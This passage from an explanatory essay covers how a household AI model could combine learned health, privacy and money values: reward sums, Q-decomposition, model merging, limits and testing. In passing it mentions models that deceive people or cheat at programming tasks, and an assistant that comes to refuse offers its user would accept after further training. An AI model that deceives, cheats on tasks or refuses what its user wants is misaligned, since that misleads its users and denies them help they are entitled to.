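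The agents kept some of what they had learned in the first stage, even when it no longer earned reward. An agent trained to pursue a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. But when the two objects shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second one. When an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, the second stage mostly strengthened its preference for red, and its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone.

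Brown and Young explain this with a small mathematical model. The agent gives each feature a value, and the value of an object is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches some target $T$. If all features are equally easy to learn, each stage changes the values $w$ to

$$w' = w + \frac{T - \phi \cdot w}{\phi \cdot \phi}\,\phi$$

where $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature. The fraction takes the amount by which the object falls short of the target and divides it equally among the object's features.

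With a target of 10 and all values starting at zero, a red diamond gives 5 to red and 5 to diamond. A red cross is then already worth 5 because it is red. It falls short by 5, so red and cross gain 2.5 each:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

After both stages, the agent prefers whichever shape it learned first. If the objects share no features, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, every feature ends up at 5 regardless of the training order.

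The household assistant might have the same trouble with caution. Suppose good answers about health are cautious and medically accurate, and good answers about privacy are cautious and discreet. An assistant that learns health first could earn most of its reward in privacy training just by being more cautious. It would then learn little about discretion, and the builders might not notice until a case came up where caution and discretion required different answers.

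Across all of Brown and Young's agents, the order of training had a small effect. Their full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer 87.7% of the time. A version given the agent's training stages but not their order reached 87.1%, while one given only the last stage reached 77.3%. Having an earlier stage matters a great deal, but which stage came first matters much less, except when the goals overlap.

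Brown and Young studied maze agents, which differ greatly from language models, and trained each agent only once, with at most two stages. Their results are a reason to try different orders on a small scale, or to mix the domains in one round, before settling on a sequence. Mixing is also risky if the data are bad. Nadaf found that when he spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains, it did more harm than the sum of the separate effects and the greater variety could explain.

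### Good conduct and knowledge of the user

Even the most favourable of these results is about how a model behaves, and none of the experiments asked a model to learn what a particular person values. OpenAI's health training made a model less likely to deceive people or cheat at programming, but it did not involve a user whose wishes about privacy the model could get right or wrong. A household assistant with the same training might explain the insurer's terms honestly, including exactly who would see the heart-rate readings, but still not know whether the user would accept €150 for them.

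It is useful for values such as honesty to spread from one domain to others because nearly everyone wants an honest assistant. But people differ in how much money they think privacy is worth, so a change that affects the assistant's conduct in the same way for every user can't teach it how much privacy is worth to each of them. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the broader question of which values an advanced AI should have calls for public deliberation.

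Spillover can look like knowledge of the user. Suppose two users train their assistants on careful health advice, and both assistants become more reluctant to share data. If one user guards their privacy and the other would gladly sell their health readings, the first user's assistant will seem to have learned what its user wants, while the same change will have made the second user's assistant worse. To distinguish spillover from knowledge of the user, builders can train assistants on the health choices of several people and check whether each assistant predicts its own user's privacy choices better than it predicts the other users'. If it doesn't, the training has changed the assistant's general behavior without teaching it anything about its user.

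The same problem affects the weights. Suppose the builders work out how much the user cares about money and privacy, then run another round of health training. The assistant may start to refuse offers the user would accept. The weights may still match the user's values, which haven't changed, but the assistant no longer acts on them. The builders would have to compare its choices with the user's after every round, including in the domains they thought they had finished.

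## Combining the learned parts into one agent

Once the builders of the household assistant have a reward function for each domain and the user's weights, they still have to turn these into one agent that plans over weeks and years. They could add up the rewards and have the assistant plan from the total, or add up each domain's estimate of how well things will go in the long run. They could also train a separate model for each domain and merge the models. These methods can produce different behaviour from the same reward functions and weights.

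### Adding rewards and planning afresh

It is safest to combine the domains' rewards at each step. The assistant takes the weighted sum of the three rewards and looks for the behaviour with the highest total over time. For any behaviour, that total is the weighted sum of the totals in the three domains, because the order of addition doesn't matter. If the reward functions and weights are right, the best plan for the combined reward is also best for the user.

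*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) notes that this only works if all the domains use the same discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward for every step it has to wait. Suppose each step is a year, the money learner uses 0.9 and the health learner uses 0.99. A 10-point gain ten years away then counts as 3.5 points today if it is in money and 9.0 if it is in health. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the mismatch grows with the delay.

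If the domains interact, the builders also have to add terms for the interactions. Some interactions depend on what the user did earlier. For example, a long run does less for the user's health if they have already run six days in a row, so the assistant's description of the situation has to include the past week.

Planning can also lead to situations that none of the learners saw. A money learner that watched the user pay bills may give a meaningless score to a plan to sell their medical history every month, and the planner will choose that plan if the score happens to be high. (Independent reward design also combines its evidence at the level of rewards, and its posterior can at least reveal that the reward is uncertain there.)

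The main drawback is that the planner has to handle every domain at once. Laroche and colleagues tested their methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man in an 11-by-11 maze. Even this small game has about 10<sup>28</sup> states. A learner responsible for a single piece of fruit needs only Pac-Boy's position, so it has just 76 states to handle.

### Adding long-run estimates

To save effort, each learner could estimate the long-run consequences for its own domain. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total future reward in domain $i$ after the assistant takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The assistant adds up the learners' estimates of $Q_i(s,a)$ and takes the action with the highest sum. This can go wrong when each learner calculates its estimate as if all later choices will suit its own domain.

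Suppose the user has a free week, and the assistant weighs only health and money, equally. It could book plan C, a week of paid outdoor work, or keep the week open and choose later between plan A, a hiking trip, and plan B, a week of overtime at a desk.

| Choice | Health | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: outdoor work | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Keep the week open, then A: hiking | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep the week open, then B: overtime | 0 | 10 | 10 |
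| Keep the week open, according to the separate learners | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The health learner values an open week at 10 because it assumes that hiking will follow. The money learner also values it at 10, because it assumes overtime. The sum is 20, so the assistant turns down the outdoor work. But the user can't hike and work overtime in the same week, so they get 10 instead of 14. Each learner is right about what its own domain could gain, but the sum combines two different futures:

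$$\sum_i w_i \max_{a} Q_i(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_{a} \sum_i w_i Q_i(s,a)$$

The two sides are equal only if some single action is best for every domain that counts.

Taking the lowest estimate instead of the sum doesn't help in this example, because the open week still gets 10 and the outdoor work gets 7. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that how the estimates are combined can greatly affect performance, and that neither the sum nor the minimum guarantees the best behaviour. Having each learner vote for its favourite plan doesn't help either, because one would vote for hiking and the other for overtime, and the outdoor work would get no votes.

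The assistant might also never make the later choice. Suppose it can put the choice off for a day, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Hiking today is worth 10 in total, and so is overtime. The health learner values waiting at 9 because it expects hiking tomorrow, and the money learner also values it at 9 because it expects overtime. Waiting therefore scores 18, and it will score 18 again tomorrow. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. In Pac-Boy, they found one next to a wall, at an equal distance from three pieces of fruit. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, walking into the wall scores 2.43 and moving towards a piece of fruit scores 2.36, so Pac-Boy walks into the wall forever.

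### Having each learner evaluate the whole agent

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave a simple repair. Each learner still estimates the rewards in its own domain, but for the choices that the whole agent makes. After each step, it updates its estimate using an algorithm called Sarsa:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

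Here $r_i$ is the reward just received in domain $i$, $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the action the whole agent takes there, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The faulty version uses another standard algorithm, Q-learning, which replaces $Q_i(s',a')$ with the highest value of $Q_i$ over all actions in $s'$.

Suppose the assistant in the example would choose hiking if it kept the week open. The health learner still assigns the open week a value of 10, but the money learner now assigns it 0. These add up to 10, so the assistant books the outdoor work.

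Russell and Zimdars state that the agent as a whole behaves optimally if every learner uses Sarsa, but not if each uses Q-learning on its own. Laroche and colleagues explain why with a proof that, when every learner observes the full situation, the sum of their separate updates equals the update a single Q-learner would make with the combined reward. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) relies on the same equivalence for a robot that chooses actions from camera images. Keeping the estimates separate lets people see which part of the reward made the robot prefer an action.

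The repair removes much of what made separate learning attractive. If the money learner observes only the user's bank account, it can't predict what the assistant will do after a diagnosis, and the guarantee no longer applies. Each learner's estimates also depend on more than its own domain. If the user's weight on money rose slightly, the assistant would choose overtime over hiking, and the health learner's value for an open week would fall from 10 to 0, although nothing about the user's health had changed. The builders can reuse a health reward function after the weights change, or in another home, but they can't reuse a long-run estimate.

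In the maze game Pac-Boy, the player gets 1 point for each piece of fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost. The maze starts with 37.5 pieces of fruit on average. Laroche and colleagues assigned a learner to each piece of fruit and each ghost. The combined learners did considerably better than two deep learning systems trained on the whole game, which levelled off at around 20 points. When each learner assumed the agent would go on to make the choices that learner preferred, the agent got the best score with the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.4, but did very badly at 0.9. When each learner based its estimates on what the combined agent would do, the agent came close to the best score with $\gamma$ at 0.9, even though none of the learners observed the full state.

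A discount factor of 0.4 makes a reward five steps away count for about 1% of its value. This hardly matters in Pac-Boy, where eating the nearest fruit is a decent strategy, but a household assistant that planned the same way would ignore most of the user's future health. Short-sighted learners also did worse than far-sighted ones when the researchers added random noise to the rewards, even when the far-sighted learners' noise had 100 times the variance.

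### When exact composition is possible

In some worlds an agent can combine what it has learned perfectly, with no further learning. Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022), in *World Value Functions*, have the agent learn a separate value for each state in which a task can end. While it heads for one end state, it gets a large penalty for finishing in any other, so it learns the best route to each. The value of a situation $s$ in a new task $M$ is then

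$$V_M(s) = \max_{g}\,\big[G(s,g) + R_M(g)\big]$$

where $G(s,g)$ is the total reward along the best route to the end state $g$, and $R_M(g)$ is the reward for finishing there.

Suppose that in the earlier example it costs 1 point to arrange the outdoor work and 2 points to arrange the hiking or the overtime. With the weight on money at 1, the assistant can work out the values for any weight on health:

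| Weight on health | A: hiking | B: overtime | C: outdoor work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 28 | 8 | 27 |

Each value belongs to one complete future, so the junction problem doesn't arise. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent in a maze of four rooms. When given the rewards for two new tasks, one of which was to reach any of the hallways, the agent could immediately compute the best behaviour for both.

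*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves a related result for combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not". An agent that has separately learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares can collect blue squares without further training. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show that the agent needs to learn only two tasks, one in which every goal is desirable and one in which none is. With 16 goals, the original method would need six. For each goal in a new task, the agent uses the value it learned in the first task if the goal is desirable and the value from the second if it isn't.

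These results require that every action have a predictable effect and that the tasks differ only in the reward for finishing. Neither condition holds in a home, where most plans can turn out in more than one way and the user's health and money change every day, not just when a task is finished.

Chance is a problem because an action can have several possible results, and its value depends on which of them the user wants. Suppose one action leads to A half the time and to B the other half. A second action leads to A 60% of the time and to nothing otherwise, and a third does the same for B. If the user wants only A, the second action is best. If either A or B will do, the first is best, because it always succeeds. An agent that evaluates one goal at a time would never choose the first action, because another action is better for each goal alone. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that in an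 unpredictable world, each possible set of desirable goals can require a different action, so ten goals could require 1,023 different actions.

One test of composition used a maze of 16 rooms where the agent sometimes slipped in a random direction. The agent's behaviour stayed close to optimal when slips were rare and got worse relative to the optimum as they became more frequent. Composition may therefore be useful for the more predictable parts of an assistant's work, such as booking appointments, even though the result would not be exactly optimal.

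### Combining language models

Developers of a language-model assistant can train a reward model for each domain, add the scores using the user's weights, and train the assistant on the total with reinforcement learning. A reward model usually scores a complete reply, so there are no later choices on which the domains could conflict. The junction problem returns when the assistant acts over many turns and its reward models are used to predict the outcome of each action.

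*Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical problems with adding rewards together. Reinforcement learning is unstable and sensitive to the quality of the reward models, and every new set of weights needs another expensive training run.

In theory, the builders could combine finished models without retraining. Training usually penalises a model for moving away from the one it started as, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best model for a reward $r$ then gives a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the builders train one model $\pi_i$ for each reward with the same $\beta$, the best model for the weighted sum is

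$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_i}$$

For example, suppose only two replies are possible and the original model gives each 50%. The health model gives the first reply 80%, and the money model gives it 30%. With both weights at 1, the first reply scores 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the second scores 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.28, so the combined model gives the first reply about 63%.

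Real models have far too many possible replies for this, and generate them one word at a time. Multiplying the probabilities for each word is only an approximation, for the same reason as in the junction example. The health and money models each rate the next word as if that same model will also write the rest of the reply.

Another way to avoid retraining is to merge the models' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name "rewarded soups". Builders start from one base model, train a separate copy on each reward and record how each copy's parameters changed. The merged model is

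$$\pi_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \omega_i\,\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the change from training on value $i$, and $\omega_i$ is how much of that change to include. Builders can then try new proportions in minutes.

The best proportions $\omega_i$ can differ from the weights the user gives each domain. Suppose a model has one parameter, $z$, and its health score falls short of the best possible by $9z^2$ and its money score by $(z-10)^2$. Separate training gives $z = 0$ for health and $z = 10$ for money. If the user weights both domains equally, the builders might average the two and get $z = 5$, for a total shortfall of 225 + 25 = 250. The best choice is $z = 1$, with a shortfall of 9 + 81 = 90, which requires a mixture that is 90% health model. The builders can't work out that proportion from the user's weights alone, so they have to try several mixtures and measure how each one behaves.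 With billions of parameters, the best compromise may not be any mixture of the two models.

### Reducing interference between merged models

Merging can also fail because the parameter changes for one value undo those for another. To address this, Xu and colleagues' method, Multi-Value Alignment (MVA), trains for one value at a time and penalizes statistical dependence between the new changes and the earlier ones. It also lets each proportion be anything from 0 to 1, without the usual rule that they add up to 1, so a merged model can include the full change for both values instead of half of each. MVA then tests many mixtures and keeps those that no other mixture beats on every value.

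Xu and colleagues started from LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023, and trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness on about 160,000 dialogues from Anthropic. Two other models scored the replies:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| Merged, with neither change | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Merged, with free proportions only | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Merged, with the dependence penalty only | 1.56 | 0.52 |
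| MVA (both changes) | 1.66 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement came from the penalty. Oddly, the results were similar at penalty strengths of 1, 10 and 50. Either a weak penalty is enough to remove the interference, or something else about the penalised training is helping.

They also compared MVA with ordinary merging, with training on one value after another, and with two methods that train on both values together. One adds the training losses for the two values, and the other (MODPO) also uses how much better the preferred reply was on the other value. MVA offered better trade-offs than all of them on these dialogues and on a second dataset about helpfulness and safety. GPT-4 also preferred MVA's replies to each competitor's on most of the values. Ordinary merging did worst where the two values conflicted most.

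Xu and colleagues' results suggest that merging can compete with joint training if builders control the interference, at least for two or three broad values in one fairly small model. The results don't show that merging would work for ten domains. The parts also depend on each other. If builders train models for health, then privacy, then money, the penalty used in training the money model depends on the changes made for health and privacy, so replacing the health model later could bring the interference back.

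### The case for keeping domains separate

These difficulties raise the question of whether the builders need to combine the domains at all. They could give the assistant a separate evaluator for each context and never combine the scores into one.

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano gives three reasons why narrow learning might be enough. People have clear instrumental goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems and understanding what they want, and a system could use all its ingenuity to pursue these without knowing anyone's ultimate values. A system could also help people deliberate with fewer mistakes, so that they work out their values themselves. And good help with short-term goals may enable people to make very sophisticated plans. The household assistant wouldn't need to know how much the user values privacy. It would help them understand the insurer's terms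 and leave the decision to them.

Christiano also has doubts about this. He expects machines to eventually make much better long-term plans than people can, and he expects people to want to use those plans. He is unsure whether anything short of ambitious learning would then be enough.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind challenge the goal of a single set of values more directly. In a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, they question the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They propose that AI systems follow the norms of each context and community, and treat lasting disagreement as normal. Their argument is mainly about differences between groups, but one person also follows different norms with a doctor than in a shop, and may never have had a single standard that covers both.

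Both arguments work best when each action belongs to one context. The insurer's offer affects health, privacy and money, so someone has to decide which evaluator applies. If the offer arrives in the banking app and the assistant uses only the money evaluator, it ignores privacy. If every evaluator has a veto, the assistant refuses the offer, but it also refuses to give a courier the user's address. Both rules are crude ways of weighting the evaluators.

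Separate evaluators can also contradict each other. Suppose an assistant follows its privacy evaluator and pays a data broker €30 to delete the user's shopping history, then follows its money evaluator the next day and sells the same history for €10. The user loses €20 each time this happens, although each decision looks reasonable in its own context. People are inconsistent in this way too, as Leibo and colleagues could reply, but an assistant can repeat the mistake every night.

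The assistant needs some way to decide what to do when an action affects several domains. This doesn't show that everyone has one hidden set of values, because the user may have to make up their mind about such cases for the first time.

### Using limits instead of a sum

Limits are another way to avoid a full set of trade-offs. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, rank the domains but let each one give up a little. An action is acceptable to domain $i$ if

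$$\max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') - Q_i(s,a) \le \varepsilon_i$$

which means that its long-run value is within $\varepsilon_i$ of the best available. The lowest-ranked domain then chooses among the actions that every other domain accepts. This avoids the worst problem of strict priority, where the lower domains hardly ever matter. The researchers used the method to combine separately learned skills in simulated robots. They apply Russell and Zimdars's repair here too, so each skill's estimates take account of what the whole robot will do.

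Suppose three plans are worth 10, 9.5 and 7 for the user's health and 0, 6 and 20 for their money. The assistant picks the second plan if its tolerance is 1 and the third if its tolerance is 3. The tolerance therefore affects how much health the assistant gives up for money, much as a weight would, and the builders still need a way to set it. Losses within the tolerance can also add up. If the assistant gives up 1 point of long-run health at each of a hundred steps, the user could lose 100 points in total.

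With many limits, there may be nothing left that the assistant can do. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, point out that with dozens of strict objectives, almost every action will look bad for at least one, so doing nothing will usually win. They suggest transforming each domain's score before adding it, so that losses count for much more than gains:

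$$f(x) = \begin{cases}\ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0\\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here is what this does to the insurer's offer and two milder versions of it:

| Health, privacy, money | Plain sum | Sum after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5, −3, +4 | +1.5 | −17.1 |
| +0.5, −1, +1.5 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| +0.5, −0.5, +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.7 |

The assistant refuses the first two offers and accepts the third, although a plain sum makes the first and third equally good. In four small grid worlds where an agent had to reach a goal without doing damage, an agent using this function learned faster than one using an existing method based on thresholds. The function needs a meaningful zero, which Smith and colleagues define as the result of doing nothing. It is also very sensitive to units. Halving the privacy numbers would cut the penalty in the first row from 19.1 to 3.5, so the builders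 still have to set weights.

### Asking when domains conflict

The assistant could also handle each domain separately and ask the user when two conflict. It wouldn't need to ask about plans that are worse than some other plan in every domain. If the assistant compares 1,000 plans whose scores in different domains are unrelated, on average about 7 plans will remain if there are two domains, and about 29 if there are three. With more domains, the user would soon have too many plans to choose from.

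Asking works better for rare decisions, such as the insurer's offer, than for the hundreds of small conflicts in an ordinary week, because the assistant needs a rough idea of the weights to decide which small conflicts are worth asking about. Each answer is also evidence about the weights, so an assistant that starts by asking will gradually learn to combine the domains, unless its builders stop it from using the answers.

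### Testing the combined agent

Before accepting the combined assistant, the builders also need to test it on cases where domains conflict, because most of the failures described here would not lower its score in any single domain. They should set some of these cases aside before any learning starts. The cases should cover every pair of domains, with both large and small stakes on each side. If the health stakes are always high enough that health should come first, an assistant that ignores money will still pass.

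The test also needs fair comparisons. The builders can check whether the assistant predicts the user's choices better than equal weights or other users' average weights would. They should also ask the user some of the questions again a few weeks later. If the user gives the same answer only 85% of the time, the builders can't expect the assistant to match the user's answers much more often than that. Small tests leave a lot of doubt, because an assistant that agrees with the user in 90 of 100 cases could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

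Some tests should involve plans with several steps, because the junction problem doesn't show up in single choices. Before the assistant carries out each plan, the builders record how much it predicts each domain will gain, and afterwards they compare the predictions with the actual gains. In the earlier example, the assistant would have predicted 20 and delivered 10. If the assistant often overestimates the total while its reward functions are accurate for each step, the fault is probably in how the builders combined the long-run estimates.

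Another test is to leave out a domain on purpose. The builders train a version of the assistant with no evidence about privacy, then check how well it predicts the user's privacy choices, and repeat this for health and money. They should compare its predictions with those for an average user, because anyone can guess that most people don't want their medical records published. They should also test how this version acts. If it sells the user's data without asking, the full assistant may do similar damage in a domain nobody thought to include. If it detects that it lacks evidence about privacy and asks the user first, that is a good sign, although a missing domain is harder to detect when it has no familiar name.

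Finally, the builders should repeat every domain's own tests after each change to the assistant, including changes that were meant for another domain, because of training spillover. They should look at the worst result as well as the average:

| Domain | Correct before the change | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 90% | 94% |
| Privacy | 88% | 80% |
| Money | 86% | 93% |
| Average | 88% | 89% |

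The average score rises by one point while the privacy score falls by eight. The builders should decide in advance how large a fall they will accept in each domain, or they will be tempted to excuse this one because of the gains elsewhere. They also have to allow for chance, because if each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even when nothing has become worse. Repeating a failed test on new cases will usually show whether the fall is real.
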